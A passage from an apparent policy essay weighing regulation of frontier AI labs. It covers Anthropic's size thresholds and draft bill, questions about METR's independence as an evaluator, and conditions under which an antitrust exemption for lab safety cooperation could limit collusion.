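Supporters can answer that the proposed rules would fall on large companies. Anthropic's framework covers companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups below those thresholds would be exempt. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the $10 million audit in the earlier example would cost 2% of revenue, so the rules protect small firms better than middle-sized ones. A speed limit that slows only the leaders would also be an unlikely way to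 protect them from competitors. A slowdown would save the leaders less than the magazine suggests, because they have already ordered chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The critics have a better case against parts of Anthropic's draft bill. The bill would set a high threshold for halting a model, override some state laws and bar other federal agencies from suspending a model. These provisions would protect Anthropic from governments as well as protecting the public from AI, and none of them would slow frontier AI development.

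The magazine also questions METR's independence. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments, so there is little sign that these ties have softened its judgement. A law could still avoid the question by having a government agency choose the evaluators.

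### Conditions that would limit abuse

An exemption could also protect ordinary collusion. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Felstead, who supports a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation, agrees that it needs conditions to stop labs from using it as cover for collusion.

Congress could begin by listing what labs may agree on, such as a waiting period, an approval rule and incident reporting. Agreements on prices, customers, wages and product plans would stay under ordinary antitrust law. If lab executives used a meeting about the waiting period to fix subscription prices, prosecutors could still charge them.

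Publishing the terms would let customers and smaller companies object before an agreement took effect. Any lab that reached the frontier should be able to join on the same terms, and companies behind the frontier should not have to join. A government official could attend the labs' meetings, as under the 2006 pandemic law, and evaluators could tell each lab only whether its rivals had complied.

An expiry date would force the labs to show that they had used the extra time for safety work. If they had merely cut costs, Congress or the agency in charge could let the protection lapse. But a fixed end date weakens the agreement, because a lab that cheats in the final months has no later period of cooperation to lose. Its rivals can foresee this and may cheat earlier. The government could reduce this problem by deciding on renewal well before each term ends, say six months ahead for a two-year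 agreement, and by making renewal depend on having no violations.
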